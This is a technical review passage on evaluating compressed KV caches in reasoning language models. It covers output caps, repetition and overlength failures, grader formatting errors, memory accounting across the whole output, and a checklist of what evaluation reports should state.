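In the fourth row, the cap is barely above the model's average output length under a higher cap, so even the uncompressed model probably hit it often. Compression makes this worse. If it lengthens the output by 40%, a problem that takes the baseline 12,000 tokens takes 16,800, and the model fails because it reaches the cap. It could still have solved the problem with a cap of 32,768.

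A cap of twice the average length can also be too low, because some outputs are much longer than the average. In *Spend Bytes on Breadth*, Qwen3-8B with a full cache averaged 15,500 to 18,500 tokens on AIME, and 10% of its runs reached the cap of about 32,000. The two compressed caches in the next table use about the same amount of memory for the model's output. One holds 512 tokens, chosen by the eviction method SnapKV-D and stored at 16 bits, and the other holds about 2,400 tokens, most of them at 2 bits.

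| Cache | Accuracy | Runs that hit the cap | Share of wrong answers from such runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 69.8% | 10% | 32% |
| 512 tokens, 16-bit | 9.4% | 91% | 98% |
| About 2,400 tokens, mostly 2-bit | 51.7% | 40% | 82% |

To check whether the cap was too low, the researchers let every run that had hit it continue to 38,912 tokens, the limit that Qwen3-8B's developers suggest for competition mathematics. With the full cache, 22 of 49 such runs finished, compared with only 2 of 437 with the 512-token cache. Most of the compressed model's capped runs were therefore stuck rather than slow, and a higher cap would have helped the baseline more. Continuing the unfinished runs takes much less compute than repeating the whole test.

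The cap also hides how much the output grows. No run can exceed it, so the average output length for a compressed Qwen3-8B could be at most about 2.1 times the baseline's. Zhu and colleagues do not state their cap, but none of their averages exceeds 15,300 tokens, so the cap may have been 16,384. If so, their figures for AIME understate the increase.

Averaging only over correct answers can make compression seem to shorten the output. Suppose the baseline writes 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 10,000 on hard ones, averaging 6,000. The compressed model writes 3,000 on the easy problems and fails the hard ones. Its correct answers average half the baseline's length, although it wrote 50% more on every problem it solved. Du and colleagues found that eviction methods can appear to produce shorter outputs for this reason. Evaluations can avoid this by comparing both versions on the same problems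 and also reporting the average over all runs.

### Repetition, wrong answers and overlength

Du and colleagues studied methods that treat the model's attention heads differently, giving some a full cache and others only a few early and recent tokens. They looked at problems that the uncompressed model had solved and sorted the compressed models' failures into three types:

- **Repetition.** In a problem about divisibility by 7, the model reasoned for about 2,000 tokens and then wrote "1111 is 7\*11\*13" over and over. (The product is actually 1,001.)
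- **Wrong answer.** In a problem about how many residents of a town own four things, the model reasoned coherently for about 6,500 tokens and answered 219. The correct answer was 73.
- **Overlength.** In a geometry problem, the model was still working through possible arrangements of four points when it reached 8,192 tokens.

Methods that evict tokens from every head, including R-KV, mostly caused repetition. DuoAttention, which keeps a full cache only for heads that look up earlier text, caused more overlength failures, in which the model still wrote fluently but made no progress toward the answer. Two methods with the same accuracy can therefore need different fixes.

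Whether a run counts as repetition or overlength depends on how the evaluator detects loops. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* describes a run in which Qwen3-8B found the correct probability in the first tenth of its output, then checked it in slightly different words until it hit the cap. A detector for repeated 24-token spans found a loop in only 6 of 115 unfinished runs at one cache size and 8 of 51 at another. It would classify most of these runs as overlength, although the model was repeating its reasoning.

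One possible explanation is that eviction deletes both a result and the record of checking it, so the model derives the result again. The researchers have not tested this, but it is consistent with how often the word "wait" appeared, which was 3.7 times per thousand tokens with the full cache, 5.0 with the 2-bit cache and 6.4 with the 512-token cache.

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* used GPT-5 to classify the errors that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B made on MATH-500. The model had abandoned a right answer in 19 of 72 failures (26%) at full precision and in 139 of 265 (52%) with 3-bit AWQ. Making words such as "Wait" and "But" less likely during decoding shortened outputs by 12–23% on average and mostly preserved accuracy, so at least some of the extra text was unnecessary.

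A run is harder to rescue once it has got stuck. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* reports that cutting unfinished runs short and making the model answer recovered about 15% of them on Qwen3-8B and almost none on two R1-Distill models.

### Answers that the grader cannot read

Most mathematics graders look for the final answer in a marked box. Sun and colleagues found that with a cache of only 64 tokens, 44–62% of wrong runs on MATH-500 contained no readable boxed answer. The uncompressed model would rarely need such a small cache, but the result shows that an accuracy score can combine incorrect answers with missing or unreadable ones.

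R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored about 8% at this size with the existing eviction method. Out of every 100 runs, about 8 gave the right answer, 46 gave a wrong answer and 46 gave no readable answer. A method that only helped the model finish and box its answer would raise the score without better preserving the reasoning. Sun and colleagues therefore treat results at this size as partly a test of formatting. Dropping the unreadable runs wouldn't solve this, because it would nearly double the score to 15% (8 out of 54).

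Grading errors can also distort scores. Lian and colleagues report that Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 0% on LiveCodeBench even without quantization, because its output didn't match the format the grading software expected. With a baseline of 0%, the benchmark couldn't reveal any damage from quantization. Comparing answers as exact strings causes smaller errors, such as rejecting a correct fraction because it is written differently. Sun and colleagues report that this can move scores by 5–10 points on small samples, so they used algebra software to recognize equivalent answers.

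A grader should sort runs into four groups: correct, wrong, finished but without an answer the grader can read, and unfinished. A person should read a sample of the third group from each method. If many contain a clear answer outside the answer box, the evaluator should fix the grader and regrade all methods, including the baseline.

### Match memory over the whole output

Two methods may have caches of the same size after reading the prompt but very different sizes later. Suppose both compress the prompt to 128 tokens, and the model then writes 1,000 more. Method A keeps compressing and stays at 128. Method B stores every new token and ends with 1,128, for an average of about 628. B uses almost five times as much memory on average, which could explain it if B solves more problems.

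Sun and colleagues encountered this while testing their own designs. Several looked competitive when their cache size matched the reference's after the prompt, but scored 5 to 12 points lower than the reference when their average cache size over the whole output matched instead.

Even the average cache size doesn't account for output length. If two methods both average 500 tokens in the cache, but one writes 4,000 tokens and the other 8,000, the second uses twice the memory-time. In *Spend Bytes on Breadth*, Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 with a budget of 1,024 tokens at 16 bits used 17% of the full cache's memory-time and scored 11.7%. With the same number of bytes holding more tokens at 2 bits, it used 10% and scored 62.9%, mainly because more of its runs finished.

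A single compression ratio can also be misleading. Cai and colleagues report a ratio of 34% on MATH-500 with a fixed cache of 1,024 tokens, dividing the cache size by the average output length. A 900-token answer fits entirely in that cache, but only about 10% of a 10,000-token answer does. Du and colleagues object that many easy problems are counted as compressed even though the method never compressed them. They instead let the cache grow with the output, so that every answer has the same ratio.

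Buffers also need counting. R-KV stores up to 128 new tokens before it compresses again, which adds an eighth to a budget of 1,024 tokens but doubles a budget of 128.

### What a report should state

For the baseline and every compressed version, a report should give:

1. The output cap, the sampling settings, and the share of runs that hit the cap.
2. The average and median output length over all runs, and the change in length on problems that both versions solved.
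3. The number of correct, wrong, unreadable and unfinished runs, and how the grader extracts and compares answers.
4. Whether the method compresses the prompt, the output or both, and whether the cache has a fixed size or grows with the text.
5. The average and peak cache size in bytes over the whole output, including scales, buffers and tokens left at full precision.
6. Memory-time and total time per problem, in addition to tokens per second.
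7. The number of problems and attempts, with an interval for the difference in accuracy and another for the difference in length.
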